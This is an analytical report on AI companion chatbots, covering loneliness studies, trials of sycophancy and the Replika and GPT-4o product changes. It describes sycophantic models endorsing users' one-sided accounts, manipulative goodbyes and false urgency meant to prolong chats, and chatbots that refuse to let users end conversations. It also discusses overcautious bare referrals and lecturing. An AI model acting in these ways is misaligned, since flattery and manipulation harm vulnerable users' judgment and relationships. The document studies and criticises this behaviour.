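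In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, one of the researchers compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness without meeting people's long-term needs. The article describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to AI companions and then see even less of other people. A single survey can't show that this happens, because it measures each person only once.

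Some of the same researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Those who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, even after controlling for their initial reasons for using it. This suggests that people who start using it out of curiosity or boredom can come to use it for companionship.

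The associations with wellbeing were very small. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later. The researchers did find an indirect link. People who used the product more at first tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower wellbeing. For someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average, this indirect link predicts wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower, and it was only just statistically significant.

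Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that companions displace human contact. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with wellbeing about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two figures gives a wellbeing loss of about 0.025 standard deviations through reduced human contact.

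By the paper's estimates, reduced contact with other people accounts for less than a third of the link between companion use and lower wellbeing, although the paper's summary states that it mainly explained the link. The rest of the association, about 0.06 standard deviations, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers measured time in person only at the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so they can't tell whether companions led people to see less of their friends or whether people with fewer friends used companions more.

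The study also lost 63 percent of its participants, largely because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who came back had been lighter users and reported lower wellbeing at the start. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they may still have missed some of the heaviest users, who matter most to the question.

### Which came first?

Suppose a man's partner leaves him, and a month later he is talking to an AI companion for two hours a night. If he then fills in a survey, his answers will add to the correlation between loneliness and heavy companion use. This is reverse causation, because the breakup made him lonely and his loneliness led to the heavy use, rather than the other way round.

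If lonely people are more likely to use a companion heavily, heavy users can be much lonelier than other people even when the companion has no effect on loneliness. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, as do 10 percent of the rest. That makes 180 heavy users, of whom 100, or 56 percent, are lonely. Among the other 820 people, 100 are lonely, or 12 percent. Loneliness is more than four times as common among the heavy users, which could be mistaken for an effect of the companion.

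Now suppose the companion cures the loneliness of 20 of the heavy users. In the survey, 44 percent of heavy users will still be lonely, compared with 12 percent of the others. This kind of correlation can therefore make a helpful product look harmful.

Surveying the same people several times lets researchers see whether a rise in use comes before or after a rise in loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), they also tracked major life events, such as moves and breakups like the man's, so that these wouldn't distort the result.

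When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness later. With a broader measure of how connected people felt, feeling less connected predicted more use later, but more use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

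A vicious circle would produce effects in both directions, but an unreliable measure could too. A single question picks up passing moods that a broader scale smooths out, so it may be more sensitive to real changes but also more likely to react to noise. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is easier to accept because it fits the reasons users give for starting. The French experiment gives some independent support to the finding that chatbots then make them lonelier, because loneliness can't have determined who was in the group that used AI.

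### Small averages and serious harm

An average effect close to zero can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a warm companion lowers emotional health by half a standard deviation in 5 percent of its users and has no effect on the others. An affected user who started at the 50th percentile would fall to about the 31st. But the average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, half the margin of error in Kirk's trial. If the other 95 percent benefited even slightly, the average wouldn't fall at all.

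Trials are also likely to miss the people at greatest risk. Researchers have to monitor participants' welfare, people in a crisis are less likely to sign up, and a month may be too short for someone to withdraw from their friends. Families have sued companies over the deaths of users, but a few cases can't establish how common such harm is or whether it would have happened without the product.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users and 0.03 percent of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million people.

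That rate can't be applied to a companion app, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one user in ten used it for company, and all the attached users were among them, the rate within that group would be 1.5 percent. A dedicated app could have an even higher rate. The estimate also covers only a single week, so the share of people who show such signs at some point in a year could be considerably larger.

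The estimate also doesn't measure harm directly, because conversations contain only what people choose to type. Someone who is fond of ChatGPT and says so every day might count as attached while living a good life. A bereaved user who has stopped seeing her friends might never mention them, so an analysis of her messages would miss it. Kirk and colleagues' 23 percent and OpenAI's 0.15 percent differ so much mainly because the first describes a modest shift in feelings over a month among people in a trial, while the second describes visible signs of attachment in the conversations of everyone who uses a general assistant.

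### Weighing relief against harm

Companion use is common enough for small effects to matter. A third of the British adults in Kirk's trial had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most of them had used general-purpose assistants. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12 percent had used companions for emotional or mental health support. None of the trials described here focused on under-18s, so they can't establish how companions affect younger teenagers.

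The relief that people report matters in itself. One participant in De Freitas's week-long experiment said it felt "really amazing" to have someone listen, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A person who feels less lonely for an hour every evening has thirty better hours in a month, which a loneliness questionnaire given on the last day won't measure. For someone in severe distress, an hour could matter a great deal, and Kirk and colleagues note reports that companions have eased suicidal thoughts.

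Older people living alone may have more to gain than students do. Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger told *Fortune* that this can't replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing". A pilot is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since the participants might have become less lonely anyway. But the result is consistent with the idea that a companion helps most when the user would otherwise be talking to no one.

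There is fairly good evidence that a warm design can increase attachment without improving people's lives, because Kirk's trial was large and randomised. The evidence that daily personal conversations with AI make the average adult somewhat lonelier is weaker, since it rests mainly on the French experiment, which needs repeating. In either case, the average harm over a month is probably small. A minority of heavy users may suffer much more, particularly those who use companions in place of other people, but nobody has measured how large that minority is or how much of their trouble companions cause.

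This evidence shows that engagement and wellbeing conflict for some users, though not for most of the time that people spend with companions. It doesn't allow a company to infer from high ratings that its product is reducing loneliness, or a critic to infer from the loneliness of heavy users that the product caused it.

An experiment with existing users would help more than another survey. Researchers could adapt the method Allcott and colleagues used for social media, and pay a random half of a companion's heavy users to cut back for two months. If they saw more of their friends and felt less lonely, their previous use had been doing harm. If they spent the extra hours alone and felt worse, the companion had been helping. The researchers would need enough people to study those with and without friends to return to separately, because the effect could well differ between the two groups.

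## Restraint: declining immediate approval for the user's sake

Restraint means withholding, for the user's sake, the reply or feature that would win the most immediate approval or use. A company shows restraint if its companion questions a user's account of a quarrel even though agreeing would earn a better rating, or wishes her good night even though hinting at "one more thing" would keep her chatting.

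Some good behaviour falls outside this definition because it costs the company nothing. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the reply that listed places to find support had the higher predicted chance of receiving a heart, so sending it also served the company's commercial interests. Restraint is a commercial problem only when the better reply is less popular, at least at first.

A companion can usually show restraint without refusing a request. For example, it can help a user write an angry message, as she asked, and add that she may prefer to send it in the morning. Restraint also doesn't require coldness, which would take away much of the comfort that companions give.

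Legal caution is hard to tell apart from restraint because both can produce the same sentence. "Have you thought about speaking to a professional?" may be good advice, or it may be there so the company can show a court that it gave a warning. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a rule of always recommending professional help when the topic is emotional. Anthropic is concerned that training a narrow habit often changes a model more broadly. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might start to put protecting itself ahead of helping people in other situations too.

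A company's motives for restraint are usually mixed. A break reminder, for example, could help users and reduce inference costs. Outsiders can't see which motive mattered more to the company, but they can ask whether it measured how the reminder affected users.

### Forms of restraint

The forms differ in what they cost the company and in how easily a user can overrule them.

| Form | Example | What the company may lose | Can the user carry on regardless? |
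|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Pointing out why the other person may have been upset | A high rating | Yes |
| Pointing to other people | Asking who else the user could talk to | The rest of the evening's chat | Yes |
| Letting a conversation end | Answering "good night" with "good night" | Extra messages | Yes |
| Withholding romantic or needy behaviour | A character that never claims to be hurt when the user leaves | Attachment, and sales of romantic features | Usually not |
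| Break reminder | A pop-up during a long session | Some minutes of use | Yes, with one tap |
| Time limit | A chat that closes after two hours | All use beyond the limit | Only if the limit allows it |

Some users of general assistants have found it hard to end a conversation. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. One participant complained that the system "won't let you have the last word". Another told a chatbot to stop and ask no more questions, but it sent another message to say it wouldn't bother them.

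The wording of a break reminder matters too. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) announced a pop-up for long sessions that asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The first is a clear choice, but the second reads more like a rating than a way to stop. Some laws now require reminders in companion products.

Time limits range from those users set for themselves, as in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, to bans, such as Character.AI's ban on chats by minors. Forms of restraint can also conflict. For example, a companion that encourages a user to see her friends may prolong a conversation she was about to end by raising the subject.

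### Three replies after a quarrel

Suppose a woman messages her AI companion late at night, in tears because her sister has called her selfish for missing their father's birthday dinner. When the companion asks what happened, she explains that she was exhausted after a week of late shifts. She then mentions that she had promised to come and cancelled only when everyone was already at the table, and she asks the companion to just tell her she was right.

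A purely validating reply might read: "You were completely right. You were exhausted, and she should have understood that. You deserve people who don't make you feel guilty for looking after yourself."

A bare referral might read: "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. If you are in distress, please contact a crisis line or a mental health professional."

A supportive reply with a suggestion might read: "What a horrible end to the week. Being called selfish by your sister must really hurt, and there's nothing wrong with needing rest. I can also imagine she was upset that you cancelled so late. Is there someone you trust who knows you both and who you could talk to tomorrow? I'm happy to keep talking tonight."

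The table gives the likely results. These are predictions, and a company would have to test them.

| | Validation | Bare referral | Support with a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that night | High | Low | Fairly high, though she may resent the doubt |
| Use that night | High, as she goes over the quarrel again | Very low | Moderate |
| Use over the following months | High if she comes to rely on it | Low, at least for anything personal | Uncertain |
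| Likely benefit | Quick comfort, but perhaps a longer quarrel | Little, unless she is in danger | Comfort and a better chance of making up |
| Main risk | She acts on a one-sided account | She feels dismissed at a bad moment | She has nobody to call, or hears a rejection |

If the companion tells the woman that she was completely right, she may next ask for help writing "Don't bother calling me again". The companion has already taken her side, so it can hardly urge her to wait without contradicting itself. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some Claude users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them.

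*Position* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026) calls for training AI models to serve users' long-term wellbeing. It cites research published in *Science* in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to help or consider others, and more dependent on the system. Anderson and colleagues recommend that models keep emotional support separate from endorsement. For example, a companion that has heard only one side of a conflict can offer support by saying "That must really hurt," which is true whoever was to blame, without endorsing the user's conduct by saying "You were completely right."

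Agreement isn't always sycophantic. If the sister had insulted the woman for being ill, "that was unkind" would be accurate, and a companion that invented a defence for the sister would be worse than one that agreed. The supportive reply avoids ruling on who was right, and the only fact it mentions is the late cancellation, which the woman herself supplied.

After the bare referral, the woman might write that she isn't suicidal and close the app. Nothing in her messages suggested that she was. If something had, the reply should have included both a crisis line and sympathy. She would most likely learn not to tell the companion when she is upset.

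The supportive reply could also go wrong. She might answer, "You're supposed to be on my side." The companion can say that it is, and that it also wants tomorrow to go well for her. After that it should probably let her talk, because repeating the suggestion would be nagging. If she mentions a cousin who gets on with both sisters, the companion can help her decide what to say to him and then wish her good night.

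A single validating reply on a bad night would probably do little harm. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, but over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the truth. A model's score won't reflect this if the test scores each reply separately. Similarly, if the woman gets the validating reply after each of ten quarrels, she has been told ten times that other people are the problem.

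### When pointing to other people fails

A suggestion to talk to a friend or a therapist assumes that the user has one, and some people don't. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study wished she had a person to talk things through with, "but I don't". Others had lost touch with friends and therapists when they moved, or couldn't afford treatment. One had asked an online therapy service for a lower rate and still couldn't pay it.

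Perhaps more often, the user has someone to talk to but doesn't want to burden them. One participant saved some things for the chatbot because friends and family get "fatigued" if someone is always complaining. Another believed that nobody is really a burden to the people they love, but still didn't want to feel like one. A companion could help by suggesting a smaller request, such as asking a friend to go for a walk, which is easier than asking her to listen to an hour about the quarrel.

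Sometimes the person the companion names is the source of the harm. If the woman's sister regularly humiliates her, "why not call your sister?" sends her back to more humiliation. Asking "is there anyone you trust?" is safer than naming a relative, because it lets the woman choose, and she knows the people in her life. A companion with memory should also use what it has stored. If a user has said that her partner reads her messages, the companion shouldn't suggest that she text a friend about him.

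The user may also hear the suggestion as a rejection. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people turn to chatbots partly for "consequence-free support", without fear of judgment or rejection and without asking anyone for emotional labour. This was especially true of people with small social networks or a history of difficult relationships. These people might gain most from another relationship, but they are also the most likely to hear "have you talked to anyone else?" as "please go away". To prevent that, the supportive reply ends with an offer to keep talking tonight.

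OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply that deals with the same problem. A user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks them, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people, and asks what makes the conversations feel easier. The question is useful because someone who fears being a burden needs different help from someone who has nobody to call. It also keeps the user chatting, so this kind of restraint needn't reduce the company's engagement much that evening. The middle of the reply, which tells the user that they "deserve connection with others too", may sound like a lecture to someone who has had a good day with friends and was only paying a compliment.

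### What experiments have tested

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned companion users to receive a suggestion to contact someone they trust, then checked whether they did and whether it helped. Break reminders in companion products also appear not to have been tested this way. OpenAI's launch announcement for its reminders included no results, and its later descriptions of the feature don't include how many people take the break or whether they are glad they did.

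Neither of the longer trials compared a companion that encourages human contact with one that doesn't. Fang and colleagues varied the voice and topic of conversations. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks, to test whether a companion affects people's relationships with others.

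The closest evidence on honest disagreement comes from overit, a chatbot designed to challenge the beliefs that keep people distressed after a breakup. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found in a randomised trial that a single session reduced distress a week later more than questionnaires alone did. An exploratory follow-up at one month suggested that a smaller advantage remained. People who gained more insight during the session tended to improve more at first, which fits the idea that the challenge helped, though this analysis was also exploratory.

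Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. So a chatbot can contradict upset people and still leave them better off on average. But the comparison group didn't use a chatbot, and a purely sympathetic one might have helped as much. A trial comparing the direct chatbot with a validating one would answer the question about the quarrel much more directly.

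Whether people ask for help may also matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day trial with the same nine-group design as Fang and colleagues'. Among people told to discuss personal topics, 43 percent of conversations were about emotional support, compared with about 10 percent among people free to choose their topics. The researchers conclude that such support is better only when people choose it, but that it shifts their preferences whether or not they do. Nobody has shown that the same holds for referrals, but if it does, a companion would do better to ask "would it help to think about who else you could talk to?" than to offer a list of names.

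Two experiments that didn't test this question directly suggest what might work. The Canadian students who texted a fellow student every day became less lonely, but the researchers had given them a partner who was expecting their messages. A companion can usually only suggest that the user find one. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced social media use, but users couldn't immediately override most of them. A reminder that users can dismiss with one tap is unlikely to have as large an effect.

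A company could quite easily run the missing trial on referrals. Suppose 10 percent of users who describe a quarrel would contact a friend or relative about it the next day anyway, and suggesting it raises that to 12 percent. The company would need answers from about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 5 percent of users answered a follow-up question, each group would need about 77,000 people, which is feasible for the largest products. The company should also ask how the contact went, so that it doesn't count a call that restarts the quarrel as a success.

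### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, plays a central part in training Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging heavy use or reliance that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to the third meaning of wellbeing used earlier.

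The constitution also covers the situation of the woman after the quarrel. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This doesn't require a referral in every conversation. Anthropic also thinks needless caution has real downsides, and it lists lecturing, moralising and condescension among the faults it wants Claude to avoid.

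The constitution also matters for companion apps, because other companies can build products on Claude and give it a persona. They may restrict what Claude talks about, but Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to manipulate users psychologically against their own interests, whatever the company's instructions. The constitution's examples of such manipulation include exploiting emotions and creating false urgency, and De Freitas and colleagues found both in the manipulative goodbyes they recorded. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour won't always match these intentions.

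In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI committed to judging its success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This standard is hard to apply to someone who came for company. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is a sensible assumption about someone who brings a new spreadsheet every morning, but a poor one about someone who comes back every night because she has stopped seeing her friends. Daily return was also one of the measures that made the sycophantic version of GPT-4o look good in April 2025.

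In the same statement, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT won't simply answer questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. This would rule out replying "You were completely right" about the quarrel.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that an update had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standard by about 80 percent in recent use. OpenAI also reports that, in deliberately difficult conversations, 97.6 percent of replies from the October version of GPT-5 met the standard, up from 50.7 percent for the August version.

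Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 42 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The automated score implies that failures fell by about 95 percent. The two results don't contradict each other, because they have different baselines, but a company that reported only the automated figure would make the improvement look too large. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the sensitive topics. All these figures measure whether replies match OpenAI's guidelines, not whether users became less reliant.

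OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the company's most concrete attempt to involve another person. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in. The message does not include any of the chat.

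This design avoids some of the ways referrals fail. The user chooses the contact in advance and can change her choice at any time, so ChatGPT won't send her to a sister who humiliates her. But someone with nobody to nominate can't use the feature. It also covers only self-harm, so neither the woman after the quarrel nor a bereaved user who slowly stops seeing her friends would trigger it. Vecchione and colleagues criticise this kind of safety system because it responds to a crisis, by which time reliance may have been growing for months.

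### Whether the models keep these promises

OpenAI's history is a reason to want outside checks. In August 2025, the company said GPT-5 had meaningfully improved at avoiding emotional reliance. In October, it published results showing that an August version of the model met the standard in only about half of a set of difficult conversations. Those conversations were chosen to provoke failures, so ordinary replies were surely better, but the results still show how much a claim of improvement depends on the test.

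Long conversations are a particular concern because emotional reliance develops over many of them. In August, OpenAI listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening. In October, it reported over 95 percent reliability in difficult long conversations, but that test covered suicide and self-harm, not emotional reliance.

Outside researchers have tested related behaviour. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which models endorsed users' questionable accounts of events far more often than people did. This bears directly on honest disagreement, though newer models may do better. The CompanionSafe tests checked for harmful behaviour in models playing a companion. But a model can avoid being cruel or controlling without ever encouraging a user to see a friend, so a good score is weak evidence of restraint.

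Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study provide a less systematic check. Several called their chatbots flatterers, or "yes-men", and one noticed that every chat ended with a series of questions. The companies that made these chatbots had publicly committed to something better for at least part of the time participants were using them, or would soon do so. The study had 18 participants, who volunteered for research on emotional use, so it can't show how common the problem is.

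Outside researchers could test restraint by giving a model 200 versions of the quarrel, some in which the user was clearly wronged and some in which she wasn't, and continuing each for twenty messages. They would score whether the model agreed with the user only when the facts supported her, whether it mentioned other people at a suitable point, and whether it accepted a goodbye. Including versions in which the obvious person to call is dangerous would catch models that automatically refer every user to someone else.

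### The paternalism objection

Paternalism means steering or overriding people's choices for their own good. A woman who asks for comfort and gets a suggestion to call her cousin has some reason to object, because she knows her family and the companion has only what she has typed to go on. If one company trained a single model for hundreds of millions of people, it would also apply one idea of a good life to all of them, and that idea might well favour sociable people over solitary ones.

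Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this objection, granting that training for wellbeing involves contested values and that a coach's pushback can become coercive. Heavy-handed guidance can also provoke people to resist it, in which case it doesn't help them. Their comparison of a good assistant to a parent who won't give in to every request for candy illustrates the danger, because an adult user isn't a child and hasn't asked for a parent.

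Their other analogies, a therapist and a mentor, work better because adults choose these people and can leave them. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that is trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would briefly explain any pushback in terms of the user's own goals. After the quarrel, it might write, "You told me in March that you wanted to fight less with your sister, so can I question this one?" The woman could overrule it or switch it to another role.

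This answers much of the objection, though Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels would still steer people. The more practical difficulty is that the people who would choose the coach, those who want honest criticism, are probably not the ones most at risk from flattery. Those who do choose it can also switch it off as soon as the criticism becomes unwelcome.

The maker of a companion trained on approval has already steered it towards replies that earn hearts or prolong chats, usually without telling the user. Openly stated restraint may respect her judgment more than flattery she doesn't know results from training. Leaving the product alone is therefore also a decision about how to influence her, though this doesn't justify every restriction.

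Some users ask for restraint themselves. Many of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had written instructions telling their chatbots not to flatter them, and one wished hers "would fight with me a little bit more". Giving such people what they ask for isn't paternalistic. But the researchers argue that these instructions are hardest to keep up in moments of distress, when they matter most. The protections they want companies to build in go well beyond a mode that people can ignore. They include limits on prolonged emotional looping, slower or shorter exchanges when a conversation becomes repetitive, and better support for stopping points that users set.

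One of their participants shows why the choice is difficult. He had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT, and after OpenAI changed the underlying model, the companion began telling him that they couldn't talk about certain things. He felt that the company had "lobotomized" her, and tried unsuccessfully to recreate her elsewhere. He also noticed signs of withdrawal when he cut back, and described his use as an addiction. An earlier limit might have spared him some of this, but this one came suddenly, after he had become attached, and it hurt him.

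Vecchione and colleagues also found that most participants used chatbots to fill gaps that friends and therapists had left. Many understood the risks and continued because the alternatives were worse. Warning these users gives them no new information, and limiting their time removes conversation without replacing it. A company that restricts their use should at least have evidence that they end up better off, and no trial has yet provided any.

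The harder a measure is for the user to overrule, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Honest disagreement and a plain "good night" need little justification, because the user can still argue or keep typing. Leaving out needy behaviour needs only slightly more justification, except when users want a jealous character in a story. A time limit that a company imposes on adults needs much stronger evidence of harm than the existing trials provide.

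Limits that people choose in advance avoid most of the objection. While calm, the woman could ask her companion to challenge her whenever she describes a quarrel, and have any change to this setting take effect only the next day. If she then demanded late one night to hear that she was right, the companion could still disagree, because she had asked it to.

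## Do users leave a companion that restrains itself?

The argument that restraint can't survive commercially has four premises:

1. Users choose companions by how the replies feel at the time.
2. So a company that shows restraint loses use.
3. Lost use is lost profit.
4. Rivals take the users who leave.

If all four premises are true, a company whose companion lets users leave when they say good night and questions their side of a quarrel will lose them to a less scrupulous rival that flatters them. The company would then lose its business without protecting anyone. This section tests the first two, which are about how users behave.

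The "so" in premise 2 marks a large inference. A user may prefer a flattering reply tonight and still cancel in March because she has grown tired of flattery. "Use" is also ambiguous, since it can mean how many messages she sends or whether she keeps coming back. A companion that answers "good night" with "good night" certainly loses a few messages that evening, but she may still return.

### What people prefer in a single sitting

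*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the most direct evidence that people prefer flattery. The 11 language models the researchers tested endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 Reddit posts by people who had asked whether they had behaved badly and been told that they had. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

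Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how people react to such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or criticised them. The researchers assigned people to treatments at random.

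The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratings for two of the experiments. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
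| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

People therefore preferred the replies that made them less likely to mend the quarrel. They also didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. What participants were told made no significant difference to how much the flattery swayed them.

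These experiments probably overstate how many users a company would lose through restraint, because the critical replies were harsh. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That is much harsher than sympathising with a woman whose sister has called her selfish, then mentioning that the woman cancelled late. Even so, people who talked to the critical model were only about 0.6 points less willing to return, on a seven-point scale.

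The effect of sycophancy may also depend on tone. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, some participants read replies in the style of a close friend and others read machine-like ones. By a rough calculation from Cheng and colleagues' published coefficients, sycophancy raised willingness to return by about 0.8 points when the replies were machine-like, but by only 0.3 when they were friendly. The difference was only just statistically significant. It could mean that people take criticism better in a friendly tone, or that flattery in a friendly tone puts some of them off.

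Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison. They had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views, but all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent of people chose the one that agreed with them. Between a fifth and a quarter chose each of the others, according to a calculation from the published statistics.

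People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 391 people, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support and validation, but no better for practical advice and new perspectives. A restrained companion might keep much of a sycophantic one's appeal if it could make people feel understood without agreeing with them. The supportive reply to the woman after her quarrel is meant to do this, but nobody has tested whether users would like it as much as flattery.

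### Whether the preference lasts

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people soon tire of a chatbot that agrees with them. Their three-week experiment had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed a personal topic with a chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral one, and the gap widened over the three weeks, even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their contact with other humans, at 5.51 points out of 7 compared with 5.70.

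In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, warm chatbots lost most of their advantage over cold ones within a month. The two results are compatible, because Ibrahim's team kept the tone constant and changed only how much the chatbot agreed with users. People may tire of a warm tone sooner than they tire of agreement.

Researchers decided how often people talked to the chatbot in both trials, so neither trial can show whether ordinary customers would have stopped using a less flattering one. Premise 1 is true of most people in a single conversation, and flattery can keep its appeal for at least three weeks. But almost half of the people who tried all three styles wanted one of the others, which is a large potential market for a more restrained companion. Cases where companies changed products that people were already using can help test premise 2.

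### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka, which makes Replika, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its annual revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject".

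*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last, and that many wrote online of heartbreak and sexual rejection. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users restore their old companion, including erotic role-play, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

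The researchers compared posts on the forum before and after the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts related to mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika forums, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. People who join such forums are probably more attached than the average user, but they may also be among the most loyal customers.

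The posts are good evidence that users were distressed, but they don't reliably show who left. A heartbroken user may keep paying in the hope that the old character will come back, while someone who has lost interest may leave without posting anything. Subscription records could also mislead. Replika sold annual subscriptions for $69.96 and lifetime ones for $299.99, so someone who bought an annual subscription in January 2023 could stop using the app in February and still count as a subscriber until January 2024.

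Luka's partial reversal is better evidence that the change was hurting the company, or that the company expected it to. Luka restored the feature only for existing users, which is also telling because new users had no erotic relationship with their companion to get back.

But Replika's update was mainly a response to a regulator, not an attempt to do what was best for each user. Luka removed something adults had paid for, whether or not it was harming them. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and for many of them the change must have felt like being rejected by a partner without explanation. A companion that suggests calling a cousin but otherwise behaves as usual would be a much smaller shock.

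### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o

Some ChatGPT users had a similar shock on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that had received a sycophantic update that April, from the menu. People who had become attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI made it available again to paying users. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

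ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that 0.1 percent could still be several hundred thousand people. The share is low partly because most users did not pay for ChatGPT and so could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with access. Even then, the great majority of people who could have gone back to GPT-4o were using something else six months later.

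ChatGPT also kept growing, to an estimated billion monthly app users by May 2026. It might have grown faster without the change, and the total doesn't show how many of the people who used GPT-4o for company left. Losing those people would also hurt OpenAI's business far less than it would hurt a dedicated companion app's.

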